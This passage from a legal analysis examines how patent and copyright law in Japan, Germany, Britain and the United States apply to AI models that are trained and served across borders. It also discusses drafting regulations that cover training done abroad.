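Their value as precedents is less certain. Chambers suggests that a cautious reader could confine them to their facts. Neither judgment concerned a method claim. *Patent Infringement by Cross-border Acts* (Suzuki, 2024) describes a 2001 Tokyo decision that did concern one. The defendant performed five steps of a six-step process and sold the resulting goods to customers, who performed the sixth. The court attributed the customers' step to the defendant when it took place in Japan. It considered that there would be no infringement if the defendant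 exported the goods and the customers finished the process abroad, though it did not find that any exports had occurred.

### Japan's plans to amend the statute

The Japan Patent Office had hoped to settle the matter by legislation. Sekiguchi (2024), in *Japanese patent-infringement case sparks discussion on territoriality legal change*, reported that the office wanted to put a draft amendment before parliament by 2026. The judgments did not immediately change its plans. In June 2025 it was still working towards a legislative test, according to *特許制度に関する検討課題について* (2025), its paper for its advisory subcommittee on patents. It reasoned that the Supreme Court had decided only individual cases, and that waiting for more rulings could take a long time.

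A year later, the Japan Patent Office took a more cautious course. Its *特許制度に関する検討課題について* (2026), written for a meeting on 16 June 2026, proposes publishing a "summary of views" to avoid hasty rule-making. The subcommittee had already approved this direction and was discussing the summary's contents. The proposed criteria are whether the invention's technical effect arises in Japan and whether there is an economic impact on the patent owner. Members could not agree on whether an important part of the invention must also be in Japan, so the summary would explain how the answer changes under each view.

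That disagreement matters for AI because in the Dwango cases the foreign server sent a program and the user's device did the processing, whereas with most AI services the foreign server does the processing and the device displays the result. The Japan Patent Office puts software services of this kind in a separate category and considers that their technical effect could still arise in Japan, in which case the server's location would again have no special meaning. But the patent owner would find it harder to win if a court also required an important part of the invention to be in Japan. Opponents of that requirement warn that it would leave such services with too little protection.

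### Inference fits these tests better than training

In the running example, a developer in country A has a model pretrained in B, a contractor in C does the reinforcement learning, and the finished model runs on servers in B for users in A. Suppose someone else holds two patents in A, one on a way of answering users' questions and the other on a training method that includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The table shows the likely results if A's courts followed each approach.

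| Approach | Answering users in A from servers in B | Training in B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Infringement if the user in A counts as the person using the invention, but not if the claim describes operating the server | Probably no infringement, because all the claimed steps take place abroad |
| Germany (Higher Regional Court, Düsseldorf) | Infringement if the claim ends with a step in A, such as displaying the answer | No infringement, because the process ends in C |
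| Germany (Mannheim) | Probably no infringement, because displaying an answer is a minor step | No infringement |
| Japan | Probably infringement for a program or system claim, unless an important part of the invention must be in A | Probably no infringement, because no user in A sets the training in motion or receives its direct effect |

Inference usually fits because a user in A sends each request and receives the result moments later. Training has no such link with A. When the contractor in C finishes its work, nobody in A has yet sent the model a request. The developer might later offer the model in A, offer it only in other countries, or keep it for its own use.

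It is also hard to say where a training method has its effect. If the method produces the same model with less computation, the saving occurs in the data centres. The Japan Patent Office raises a similar problem with a patented cooling device for a server abroad, which has no direct technical effect in Japan even if Japanese customers use the server. If the method produces a model that gives better answers, people in A benefit, but only when the model is later run, which is a separate act. The German court in the prenatal case refused to count what happened to a result after the patented process was complete.

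Engineers in A might start a training run over the network, monitor it and receive the weights, while machines in B do the automated work. The patent owner could reply, citing *Illumina*, that these engineers use the training method in A, much as the British laboratories would have used their test in Britain. But the laboratories would also have carried out part of the claimed method, the DNA sequencing, in Britain, whereas the engineers perform none of the claimed computation in A. The argument is weaker still for the work in C, because the contractor runs the training itself, as RIM ran its gateway.

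Under the Düsseldorf approach, the order of the stages matters more than their size. The court said that the foreign steps in making a half-finished product count against whoever completes it in Germany, but that foreign steps do not count if the manufacturer starts in Germany and finishes abroad. Suppose the developer moved the reinforcement learning from C to A and left the pretraining in B. A court might then attribute the pretraining to the developer if it treated model weights like a half-finished product. Whether German law allows that is a separate question. If the developer instead did the pretraining in A and the reinforcement learning in C, it would probably avoid the patent, even though more than half of the computation took place in A.

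A regulator that adopted these tests would have a further problem with training, because some risks that might concern it, such as theft of the weights or the developer's own use of a dangerous model, can arise before the model has outside users. A duty that depends on use in A would begin too late to deal with those risks.

### One service, many national laws

Tests that weigh several factors are hard to apply in advance. The Supreme Court of Japan did not rank its reasons or explain what would happen if one were missing. Chambers sets out the reasons as separate points but acknowledges that other readings are possible. In Germany, courts may disagree on whether a company's last processing step must be in the country.

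The trial judge in *Menashe* rejected this objection because he thought difficult borderline cases were no reason to excuse an obvious one. That is a good answer to a company like FC2, which built its service for users in the country whose patents it infringed. It is less helpful to a company that offers one service worldwide and has a few customers in many countries.

The Japan Patent Office reports a related concern among those who want an important part of the invention to be in Japan: if other countries adopted a test as broad as Japan's without that requirement, a Japanese company could infringe patents in a country where it did no business. As more countries followed, one service could infringe patents in several countries at once. Companies would also have to search more countries' patents before launching a service. In the office's survey, 93.5% of 459 companies already made such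 searches, yet nearly two-thirds of those that answered a related question had received a warning or been sued over someone else's patent.

The approaches can also overlap, even within one country's case law. Under *Menashe*, the customer in A may be the person who uses an AI system, while under *RIM v. Motorola*, the provider in B may be the person who operates the method. If the inventor has suitable claims in both countries, a single answer from the model could infringe a patent in each. Moving the server to B would then expose the provider to patents in B as well as those in A, where its customers are.

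This objection is weaker against a regulation than against a patent. A provider can find out fairly easily whether a country regulates AI services, whereas a relevant patent may be one of thousands and its scope may be unclear until a court interprets it. A legislature can also protect providers from accidentally falling under the rules by exempting services with few users in the country, while a patent court applying a test of substance has no such threshold.

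## Exporting software and importing the results of a process run abroad

British, German and Japanese courts had to work out for themselves what counts as using or supplying an invention at home when the server is abroad. In the United States, Congress has added two cross-border rules to the patent statute, one for parts sent abroad for assembly and one for products made abroad by a patented process and then imported. Whether either rule applies to a file of model weights depends on a few decisions about software, drug research and dental appliances.

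### What Congress added in 1984 and 1988

Congress enacted Section 271(f) in response to *Deepsouth*, the case about a shrimp machine shipped in three boxes. Under the U.S. Code's *Infringement of patent*, a company infringes if it supplies "all or a substantial portion of the components" of a patented invention from the United States in a way that actively induces someone to combine them abroad, if that combination would infringe in the United States. A second paragraph covers even a single component if it is "especially made or especially adapted" for the invention and is not an ordinary commercial item with substantial other uses. The supplier must know this and intend the combination.

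Section 271(g) covers imports. Before 1988, as Cotropia (2007) explained to a Senate committee, the owner of a process patent could sue only over use of the process within the United States. If a competitor ran the process abroad and shipped in the product, the owner could only ask the International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency, to keep the goods out. Section 271(g) makes it an infringement to import, sell or use in the country any product "made by a process patented in the United States". It no longer covers a product that later processes have "materially changed" or that has become a "trivial and nonessential component" of another product.

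A patent owner can rarely inspect a factory overseas, so Congress also eased the burden of proof. Law360's *Overlooked Patent Cases* describes a rule that lets a court presume the maker used the patented process if this is substantially likely and the owner has first made a reasonable effort to find out.

On their face, the two provisions could cover weights leaving the country and weights entering it. The courts have read them more narrowly.

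### Microsoft's master disk

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Microsoft Corp. v. AT&T Corp.* (2007) concerned a patent on a computer that digitally encodes and compresses recorded speech. Windows contained code that could do this. Neither Windows nor a computer without it infringed the patent, but a computer with Windows installed did.

Microsoft wrote Windows in Redmond, Washington, and sent each foreign computer maker a master version, on a disk or by encrypted transmission. The maker copied the master, installed the copies on its computers and sold the computers abroad. Microsoft accepted liability for computers sold in the United States. AT&T also wanted damages for the computers sold abroad, arguing that Microsoft had supplied a component of them from the United States.

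The court ruled for Microsoft by seven votes to one. It held that the component was a usable copy of Windows, because nobody can install code in the abstract. It compared abstract code to a blueprint, which may explain exactly how to build a device without being part of it. The copies on the foreign computers were made abroad, so Microsoft had not supplied them from the United States. Under section 271(f), liability depends on "the very components supplied from the United States, and not copies thereof".

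AT&T objected that copying software is so quick and cheap that the extra step should not matter. The court answered that people can also copy keys and machine parts from a master, and that judges have no basis in the statute for deciding when copying is easy enough to ignore. It added that courts presume American law does not apply abroad. Under AT&T's reading, one shipment from Redmond would have created new liability every time someone abroad made a copy. AT&T already held patents on the invention in Canada, Japan and four European countries, which it could try to enforce. The court conceded that its reading might leave a loophole, but left it to Congress to close.

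Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought software was more like the roller that makes a player piano play than like a blueprint. He called the master disk the equivalent of a warehouse full of components. The piano roller comparison fits software, and it also fits model weights, since they determine each output the computer calculates. But it does not answer the majority's point about copies, because it does not change where the copies are made.

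The decision left open whether Microsoft would have been liable if the foreign maker had installed Windows straight from the American disk and then removed the disk. Four of the seven justices in the majority declined to answer. Justice Alito and two others would have said no, because no physical part of the disk stays in the computer.

### Weights sent abroad

Suppose an American patent claims a server that runs a language model in a particular way. A developer in the United States sends one file of suitable weights to a company abroad, which copies it onto a thousand servers. Because the company makes those copies itself, *Microsoft* rules out liability for nearly all the servers. At most, the patent owner could argue about a server that runs directly from the file the developer sent. Even that argument is doubtful, because a network transfer leaves the original at home and writes a new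 copy abroad.

The owner may also have difficulty showing that the weights are a "substantial portion" of the components if the foreign company provides the servers and the rest of the software. The paragraph on single components does not have this requirement, but a general-purpose model has many uses unrelated to the patent. A model fine-tuned solely for the patented system would fit that paragraph better.

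Section 271(f) does not apply to patented methods. In *Cardiac Pacemakers v. St. Jude* (2009), the patented method consisted of determining a heart condition, selecting a type of electric shock and delivering it. St. Jude exported implantable devices that could perform these steps. The full Federal Circuit reasoned that the components of a method are its steps, and that supplying a step is a "physical impossibility". It overruled its own decision from a few years earlier, which had held that exporting a catalyst for use in a patented chemical process could infringe.

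Judge Newman dissented, pointing out that "patented invention" includes processes everywhere else in the patent statute and arguing that Congress meant the provision to prevent evasion of every kind of patent. Her reading of that phrase is more natural, but the majority's case rests on the surrounding words, since "supplies" and "components" fit physical parts much better than a series of actions.

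An outside brief had suggested that a company could perform an early step of a method in the United States and export the resulting object, so that someone abroad could perform the remaining steps. The court rejected this argument, saying that it confuses a step with its result. A similar arrangement is likely in AI. A developer could carry out the pretraining stage of a patented training method at home, send the pretrained weights to a contractor abroad and have the contractor finish the method. Section 271(f) would not apply, because the exported weights are the result of a step. The all-steps rule from *NTP* would not help the patent owner either, because the contractor performs the remaining steps abroad.

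### Drug research done overseas

The leading decision on imports is the Federal Circuit's *Bayer AG v. Housey Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2003). Housey held patents on a method of searching for drugs. Scientists create cells that produce more of a certain protein than the original cells do, apply a substance to both kinds, and compare the reactions to see whether the substance activates or inhibits the protein. Housey accused Bayer of infringing the patents under section 271(g) by importing research data obtained with this method and by selling a drug that the method had identified.

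Housey lost on both points. The court interpreted "made" as "manufactured", which limited the provision to physical goods and excluded the data. The drug was a physical good, but the screening process had only identified it, not manufactured it.

According to a summary in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, *Bayer AG v. Housey Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, the court thought "made" was ambiguous and looked elsewhere in the statute for its meaning. The exceptions for products that later processes change, or that become minor parts of other products, seemed to make sense only for tangible things. The legislative history also referred throughout to manufacturing. The court acknowledged that it might be wrong about what Congress wanted, and said Congress was "in a far better position to draw the lines", in a passage quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Importing Data Does Not Infringe U.S. Process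 Patents* (2003). The U.S. Code lists no amendment to section 271(g) since 1994 and none to section 271(f) since 1984, so Congress has not acted on the suggestion in either case.

Barthalow (2005), in *Bayer AG v. Housey Pharmaceuticals*, argues that the ruling encourages companies to do their early research abroad, as some already did to avoid American patents. He would treat a drug as the product of the screening that discovered it. He relies on a 1996 case in which the Federal Circuit applied section 271(g) to human growth hormone imported from Israel, although the patented process made only a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that bacteria then used to produce the hormone.

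His point about incentives is sound, but the comparison is weaker. The bacteria made the hormone by following the DNA in the plasmid, whereas a drug's chemistry is the same however it was discovered. Extending the provision to information would also make imports hard to contain, since scientists can carry research results into a country in their memory.

The test in *Bayer* is whether the process manufactured a physical article, so downloaded model weights fail it whatever they can do. A court that instead asked what the product does might treat weights differently from a laboratory report. Weights are numbers in a file, like Bayer's data, but a computer uses them directly to produce something, so they also resemble the plasmid in the growth hormone case.

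### Digital teeth from Pakistan

The ITC seemed to offer patent owners another route, because it can order a company to stop importing. Its authority, under section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, covers unfair acts in the importation of "articles". The Federal Circuit's *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission* (2015) tested whether a data transmission could be an article. ClearCorrect made clear plastic aligners that straighten teeth in stages:

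1. Its American company scanned a physical model of the patient's teeth and sent the scan to an affiliate in Pakistan.
2. The affiliate set the final position of each tooth and created a digital model for each stage along the way.
3. It transmitted these digital models to the United States.
4. The American company 3D-printed the models and moulded an aligner from each one.

Align Technology, a competitor, held the patents, some of which claimed methods of producing the digital data. The ITC found that the affiliate had performed those methods in Pakistan and unlawfully imported the results. This is the American case closest to training a model abroad and downloading the weights.

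The Federal Circuit reversed the decision, with Judge Newman again dissenting. The majority consulted dictionaries from around the time of the original 1922 act, which defined an article as a "material thing". It acknowledged that electrons have mass, but thought common sense was enough to distinguish a transmission from a material thing.

The court noted that the data had not arrived on a disk or thumb drive, so the ITC might be able to stop a courier carrying the weights but not a download of the same file. According to Finnegan's *Expert Q&A on AI and Section 337 Investigations*, the ITC may also have authority when someone in the United States adds the software to an imported product. A company that imports robots and then downloads a model onto them would therefore be more exposed to an ITC case than one that offers a chatbot.

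### When data can be a product in Germany

German law also protects products obtained directly from a patented process, and the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has been more open to treating data as such a product. Its decision in *Rezeptortyrosinkinase II* (2016) concerned a patented test for a genetic rearrangement that indicates a higher risk of cancer. Grünecker's *BGH Rezeptortyrosinkinase II* explains that a laboratory performed the test abroad and sent the result to Germany.

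The patent owner lost, as Housey had, but the German court did not require a physical object. It held that data can be the direct product of a process if the process gives the data "tangible technical properties" (translation from Wolters Kluwer's *Germany*) and the data could therefore be the subject of a product patent. A test result does not qualify because it only presents information. The court had earlier accepted that video encoded in the MPEG-2 format could qualify. Taylor Wessing (2017) explains that the protection in that case attached to the video's technical format, not its content. The firm also warns that a laboratory that performs some of the steps in Germany may still infringe the method patent directly.

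Weights would be a hard case under this test. Two training methods applied to the same model design usually produce files of the same size and layout but with different numbers. A court could regard the numbers as content, like the pictures in a video. The patent owner could reply that the numbers control how a computer behaves, while a test result only informs a doctor. The owner would have the strongest case if the patented method changed the form of the file. For example, some methods restrict each weight to a few possible values so that the model needs less memory. Like video encoding, these methods give the data a structure with a technical advantage.

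### What is settled for weights and what is not

None of these decisions concerned an AI model, but several leave little doubt about how they would apply to one. The table assumes that the patent is valid in the country concerned.

| What the company does | Likely result | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a patented training method abroad and downloads the weights in the US | No infringement, and the ITC cannot act | Follows from *Bayer* and *ClearCorrect* |
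| Does the same, but brings the weights in on a disk or inside a robot | Uncertain, because training did not manufacture the disk or the robot | Undecided |
| Trains abroad by the patented method, keeps the weights there and answers US users over the network | No infringement of the training patent | Follows from *Bayer*, since no physical product enters the country |
| Sends weights from the US to a company that copies them onto its own servers abroad | No infringement of a system claim through those copies | Follows from *Microsoft* |
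| Sends weights from the US to a company that runs the received file itself | Probably no infringement | Undecided, though three justices would have rejected liability |
| Exports weights or chips for use in a patented method abroad | No infringement under section 271(f) | Follows from *Cardiac Pacemakers* |
| Runs a patented training method abroad and downloads the weights in Germany | Depends on whether the method gives the file technical properties | Undecided |

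A company that downloads the weights and runs the model in the United States can still infringe another patent, such as one on a method of inference, but the patent on the training method does not cover that use. According to Klarquist's *Sec. 271(g) Infringement*, *Syngenta v. Willowood* held that section 271(g) does not require a single company to perform the whole process. That holding does not help the owner of the training patent when several companies shared the training, because the provision still requires a physical product.

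### Drafting a rule on models trained abroad

A rule on the product lets a regulator influence training in countries where it has no authority, but the American decisions show how ordinary trade terms can make such a rule ineffective. If country A bans the "import" of untested "products" or "articles", a developer will argue that these words don't cover a download. The legislature can prevent this by naming model weights in the rule and covering them however they are delivered, including electronically. The American export control on weights, since repealed, did name them and, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, extended to some weights produced abroad.

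A rule that names the weights, such as a ban on importing untested ones, does not cover a model whose weights never enter the country. In the running example, the finished model runs on servers in B, and users in A receive only answers. Even if A banned "marketing a model", the developer could argue that it sells answers and keeps the model to itself. A similar argument worked in *NTP*, where RIM's paid service did not count as a sale of the patented methods. The rule should therefore state that giving users in A access to a model over a network counts as supplying it.

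Section 271(g) stops covering a product once later processes have materially changed it, and a developer could argue that fine-tuning has done the same to its model. To survive fine-tuning, A's rule has to cover models derived from the original weights. A may then want to exempt small firms that make minor adjustments and leave the main duty with the original developer. A rule about derived weights would still not cover distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Like the drug in *Bayer*, the new model owes much to the earlier process but is made by a separate one.

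The rule needs a limit, as the court's caution in *Bayer* suggests. If A regulated everything that a foreign-trained model had helped to produce, the rule would cover reports, designs and medicines whose sellers might not know which model their suppliers had used. A rule limited to the weights and access to the model would apply to companies that can find out how the training was done.

An export rule should apply when the developer sends the weights abroad, because that may be the only act that takes place at home. After *Microsoft*, a legislature that also wants to control copies made abroad should say so expressly, or make the export licence conditional on what the recipient does with the weights.

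## Damages for use abroad that follows from an act at home

The American cases so far have mostly been about whether anyone infringed a patent in the United States. Once someone has, the court must decide how much the infringer owes, and one infringing act at home may have led to sales or computation all over the world. If damages can take that foreign business into account, a company cannot avoid paying for infringement by moving the computation abroad.

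The answer depends partly on the presumption against extraterritoriality, under which American statutes do not apply abroad unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court also relied on this presumption in *Microsoft*. Holbrook's *Boundaries, Extraterritoriality, and Patent Infringement Damages* (2017) quotes the Court's remark that the presumption applies "with particular force in patent law".

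### The two-step test

The Supreme Court set out its current test in *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community* (2016). The European Community accused the tobacco company RJR Nabisco of laundering drug money through cigarette purchases. It sued under RICO, a statute against organised crime. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) quotes the test, which has two steps:

1. The court asks whether the statute gives "a clear, affirmative indication" that it applies abroad. If it does, the limits that Congress wrote into the statute determine its reach, and the court does not go on to the next step.
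2. If it does not, the court identifies the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the interests it protects. The statute applies if the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States, even if other conduct took place abroad.

Two provisions of the same statute can differ in how far they reach abroad. RICO, for example, punishes patterns of listed crimes, including money laundering, which expressly covers acts by Americans "outside the United States". All seven justices who took part agreed that RICO's criminal provisions therefore reach as far abroad as the listed crimes do. But they held, four to three, that Congress had not clearly extended the private right to sue to injuries abroad, so a private claimant must show an injury in the United States.

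The second step gives judges a lot of discretion. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon* cites Lea Brilmayer's criticism that Congress has to be emphatic at step one, while judges decide at step two which domestic contacts count. In a 2010 securities case, for example, the alleged fraud took place in Florida and the affected transaction in Australia. The Supreme Court decided that the statute focused on the transaction, so it did not apply. The statute would have applied if the court had chosen the fraud as the focus.

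*Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) made the second step stricter. Hetronic, an American company, makes remote controls for construction equipment. Abitron, its former licensed distributor, put Hetronic's trademarks on products made in Europe. It sold most of them abroad, but some reached American customers. According to Justia's *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc* (2023), a jury awarded Hetronic about $96 million, and the appeals court held that the trademark statute covered all of Abitron's foreign infringing conduct.

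The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the appeals court but split five to four over the test. Four justices would have required only that the statute's focus, consumer confusion, be in the United States. The majority required the relevant conduct to be there too, which for trademarks means the infringing "use in commerce". The Transnational Litigation Blog, whose author had filed a brief supporting the minority's view, objects that the majority's test may exclude cases Congress wanted to cover when its concern was harmful effects. Likewise, if a statute to protect Americans from dangerous AI models did not mention foreign conduct, it might not cover a developer that did everything abroad, even if the harm occurred in the United States.

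### Chips designed at home and sold abroad

*Carnegie Mellon University v. Marvell Technology Group* (2015) concerned patented methods for reading data accurately from a hard disk. Marvell used the methods in the United States while designing and testing chips for disk drives. Because it performed every step there, the all-steps rule from *NTP* did not protect it. But foreign factories made the chips, and most of the chips never entered the United States.

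A jury awarded the university about $1.17 billion, at 50 cents a chip. The Federal Circuit upheld about $278 million of this, for the chips that entered the United States. It ordered a new trial on whether Marvell had sold the other chips in the United States even though they were made and delivered elsewhere. The parties settled before that trial.

The court accepted that Marvell's foreign sales were tied closely enough to its infringement at home to have been part of a royalty agreement between the parties. But it counted a chip towards the royalty only if someone had made, used or sold it in the United States or imported it. Holbrook criticises the Federal Circuit's decisions of this period for lacking nuance. He argues that courts should consider whether a damages award conflicts with foreign law.

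### Surveys at sea

Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court took a broader view of foreign losses in *WesternGeco LLC v. ION Geophysical Corp.* WesternGeco held patents on ocean-floor survey systems in which a ship tows steerable cables carrying sound equipment. ION made components in the United States and shipped them to companies abroad. Those companies assembled competing systems and won oil companies' survey contracts that would otherwise have gone to WesternGeco.

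ION had infringed under section 271(f), which covers exported components. The jury awarded $93.4 million in lost profits and $12.5 million in royalties, according to JD Supra. The Federal Circuit reversed the lost-profits award because the surveys had taken place abroad.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. It went straight to the second step of the test and held that the focus of the damages provision is the infringement. The infringement here was supplying components from the United States, so the award was a domestic application of the statute. The Court described the overseas events as "merely incidental to the infringement".

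According to a summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens, Justice Gorsuch worried in his dissent that other countries could use their own patent laws in the same way to exert control over the American economy. The concern is serious for AI because, if a model's development passed through three countries and infringed a patent in each, patent holders could claim damages in all three based on the same worldwide revenue. The majority left open how far an award might be limited by other doctrines, such as proximate cause, which excludes losses too remotely connected with the wrong.

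### What the patent owner must prove

The Federal Circuit extended *WesternGeco* to ordinary infringement in *Brumfield v. IBG* (2024). Trading Technologies, the original plaintiff, held patents on a display for commodity traders that kept the price scale still so that traders would not click on the wrong price. It claimed the invention as methods and as storage media containing the code. IBG marketed trading software worldwide that included a feature called BookTrader.

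Trading Technologies calculated a royalty of about $962 million by counting every user of the software worldwide, including those who never used BookTrader. The jury awarded $6.6 million, which matched IBG's calculation based on 10 cents for each unit that users in the United States sold through BookTrader.

One of Trading Technologies' arguments for foreign damages was that IBG had "made" the product in the United States by designing and programming it there. The trial judge did not let the jury consider this argument. On appeal, the Federal Circuit agreed with Trading Technologies on the law, holding that *WesternGeco* also covers infringement under section 271(a) and awards of royalties, and that it replaces the territorial analysis used in *Carnegie Mellon*. But the court upheld the judge's decision because Trading Technologies had not connected the foreign use to an infringement in the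 United States.

A court usually sets a royalty by imagining that the two sides negotiated just before the infringement began and asking what the infringer would have paid for permission. Foreign business can increase that amount only if it makes the domestic infringement itself more valuable. This could happen if the infringer could not have earned certain profits abroad without infringing at home. The court called this connection a "necessary beginning" but did not decide whether it would be sufficient.

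Trading Technologies' argument failed at an earlier step. Its patents covered methods and storage media, not software in the abstract, so designing the software did not infringe them. The court also noted that, by Trading Technologies' own account, IBG had developed BookTrader before the patents were issued. That work was lawful, and IBG would not have paid extra later for permission to do what it had already done.

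### Columbia's master copies

Columbia University tried to use *Brumfield* in its case over Norton's antivirus software. The trial judge had multiplied the jury's award by 2.6, to $481 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court Overturns $481M Award to Columbia University Over Software Claim* (2026). On 11 March 2026, the Federal Circuit set aside the whole judgment and ruled out the royalty for foreign sales even if the patents prove valid.

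Norton sent its software from servers in the United States to servers around the world, and customers downloaded it from one nearby. Columbia's best argument relied on its patent claim to a storage medium containing the instructions, because that claim did not require a processor. The court accepted that Norton might have created such a medium on an American server, but said that Norton did not export that medium. The foreign customers' copies were created on their own hard drives, outside the United States.

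Columbia also argued that Norton had infringed by making master copies in the United States, and that those copies made the foreign sales possible. The court did not decide whether this theory was valid, because the jury had never considered it. The trial took place before *Brumfield*, and at Columbia's request the judge had told the jury to award damages for foreign sales if the product was "made in or distributed from the United States".

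A similar dispute could arise if a developer keeps a master file of model weights in the United States and copies it to servers abroad. After *Columbia*, the foreign copies do not infringe an American patent on a storage medium containing the weights, but the master file might, and its value to the developer comes largely from the copies. According to the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, *Brumfield* left open how strong the causal connection must be and whether causation alone is enough, among other questions.

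### Testing at home and training abroad

Under these decisions, an act at home can make a developer liable for computation abroad. Suppose an American patent covers a training method that reduces the computation needed. A developer tests the method on small models in Virginia, then uses it for full-size training runs in Canada, where it saves $40 million. The Canadian runs do not infringe the patent, but the tests do because the developer performs every step of the method in Virginia.

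The patent owner could argue that the royalty for the tests should reflect the $40 million, because the developer could not risk using the method at full scale without them. The developer could reply that it could have run the tests in Canada instead. If that would have cost only $1 million more, permission to test in Virginia was worth about $1 million, not a share of $40 million. *Brumfield* favours the developer here because damages under it depend on whether the foreign profits would have been available without the domestic infringement. The owner's claim would be stronger if the tests depended on equipment or staff that the developer could not easily move.

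Patent damages therefore do the least to discourage relocation when it is easiest. They also require an infringement at home. If the developer had done nothing in Virginia except order the Canadian runs, it would not have performed the patented method there. A regulator does not have this problem, because a legislature can attach the duty to the order itself.

### Statutes that state their own reach

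In the running example, a developer in country A has its model trained in B and C and offers the finished service to users in A. Suppose A is the United States and the developer orders the training from its head office there. The table applies the two-step test to four invented statutes.

| Wording of the statute | Does it clearly reach abroad? | Likely focus | Does it cover the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
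| "Nobody may train a large model without a safety plan." | No | Training, which takes place in B and C | Probably not |
| "Nobody may order the training of a large model without a safety plan." | No | The order, which the developer gives in the United States | Probably |
| "Nobody may endanger consumers with a large model that has no safety plan." | No | Consumers' safety in the United States | Only if the developer's relevant conduct, such as selling the service, is also there |
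| "Nobody may train a large model in any country without a safety plan if the model will serve users in the United States." | Yes | The court does not need to decide | Yes |

The fourth statute avoids the presumption because it expressly states its reach. This is the main reason patent owners' losses do not predict that regulators will lose. *Deepsouth* and *NTP* interpreted a provision that Congress had limited to acts "within the United States", and *Microsoft* interpreted a narrow exception to that limit. The courts did not hold that Congress lacked the power to go further.

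Broad wording does not always make a statute apply abroad. The trademark statute in *Abitron* applied to all commerce that Congress may lawfully regulate, which includes foreign commerce, but the Supreme Court did not treat that as a clear indication that the statute applied abroad. A legislature should therefore name the foreign conduct it wants to cover. It should also state the limits of that coverage, because a court that finds a clear indication at step one will not use the statute's focus to narrow it. The fourth statute, for example, would cover every large training run in the world without its condition about American users.

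An agency relying on an older statute is in a weaker position than a legislature writing a new one. If the statute does not mention conduct abroad, a developer can invoke the presumption against extraterritoriality, much as Microsoft did against AT&T. The agency would then do better to regulate something the developer does at home, such as ordering the run or selling access to the model, if the statute gives it power over that act.

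## Copyright claims over models trained abroad

To train a model on a photograph or a song, a developer has to copy it by downloading the file, storing it in a dataset and running it through the chips. Courts disagree about whether this needs the copyright owner's permission, but the owner at least has a clear act to sue over. The owner loses that advantage if the developer does all the copying abroad, because copyright is as territorial as a patent. Owners have therefore looked for something that still happens at home, such as the arrival of the finished model or an answer that repeats their work. One German court has also judged the foreign copying itself, under foreign law.

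### Why Getty dropped its training claim

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in the English High Court over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Its broadest claim was that Stability had infringed copyright by copying Getty's photographs during training. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, Getty eventually accepted that there was no evidence of any training or development in the UK, and abandoned the claim. It also dropped a claim about the images the model produced, because Stability had blocked the prompts that led to infringing images (Farmaki, 2025). A claim over Getty's database depended on the other two, so it ended too.

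Getty made these concessions at the end of the trial in 2025, so the court never ruled on training. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, later required her order to record that Getty had withdrawn the training claim and that the court had not decided it.

The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can train outside the UK and UK copyright law will not reach them. That fairly describes the law on training, but it follows from territoriality, not from anything the judge decided. Getty's concession was about evidence. A developer that had kept its dataset on a British server could still face such a claim if the copyright owner found out. Getty complained about the difficulty of finding out in a statement published by Press Gazette, saying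 it had spent millions of pounds pursuing a single developer and asking governments for stronger transparency rules.

### How an import claim gets around the location of training

Getty still had a claim for secondary infringement. British copyright law distinguishes between making an infringing copy and dealing in one afterwards, and Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* describes secondary infringement as a rule about these later dealings. In a typical case, a printer abroad copies a book without permission. The publisher cannot sue the printer under UK law, but it can sue a company that knowingly brings the copies into Britain to sell.

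The rule works through a hypothetical test. An imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright, even though the maker was somewhere else. Getty applied this test to the model weights:

1. Stability trained the model abroad, so the copying involved did not infringe UK copyright.
2. The court should imagine the same training taking place in Britain.
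3. That training would have infringed Getty's copyright, because it involved copying the photographs without a licence. The weights are therefore an infringing copy.
4. Stability made the weights available for download in Britain, and so imported or dealt in an infringing copy.
5. Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that the weights were an infringing copy.

With this claim, Getty no longer had to prove where the training took place. It had to show only that the training would have infringed copyright had it happened in the UK, and that the model was downloaded there. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) calls the claim a novel attempt to overcome territoriality. The firm adds that, had Getty won, any UK download of a generative model trained on unlicensed copyright works could have infringed copyright.

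### Weights can be an "article" but not a "copy"

Stability responded that an "article" had to be a physical object, and that an article could not be an infringing copy unless it contained a copy of the work.

In her judgment of 4 November 2025, the judge rejected the first argument. She wrote that an article "is capable of being an electronic copy stored in intangible form" (Wiggin, 2025). One of her reasons, according to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, was that related terms in the statute expressly cover electronic media. The American court in *ClearCorrect*, the case about digital models of teeth, had read "article" the opposite way. Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v Stability AI* suggests that the English reading also departs from EU copyright principles.

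Stability won on its second argument. The judge found that the weights stored none of Getty's photographs and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory). Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* (2025) summarises the principle that using infringing copies to create something does not make the result an infringing copy. For example, if a student photocopies a textbook without permission and then writes an essay based on it, the essay is not an infringing copy, even though the photocopy is.

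American patent law covers products made abroad by a patented process, whether or not they resemble a protected work. After *Bayer v. Housey*, however, the product must be a physical object, so the owner of a patented training method has no claim over a downloaded model. English copyright law has a different limit. The High Court accepted a file of weights as an article, but required it to contain the work, so a downloaded model is outside that law too unless it has memorised its training data.

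The judge accepted that an article can be intangible, so under her reasoning a downloaded model would be an infringing copy if it stored a protected work and training it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Her finding on storage covered only Stable Diffusion, and another model might store more.

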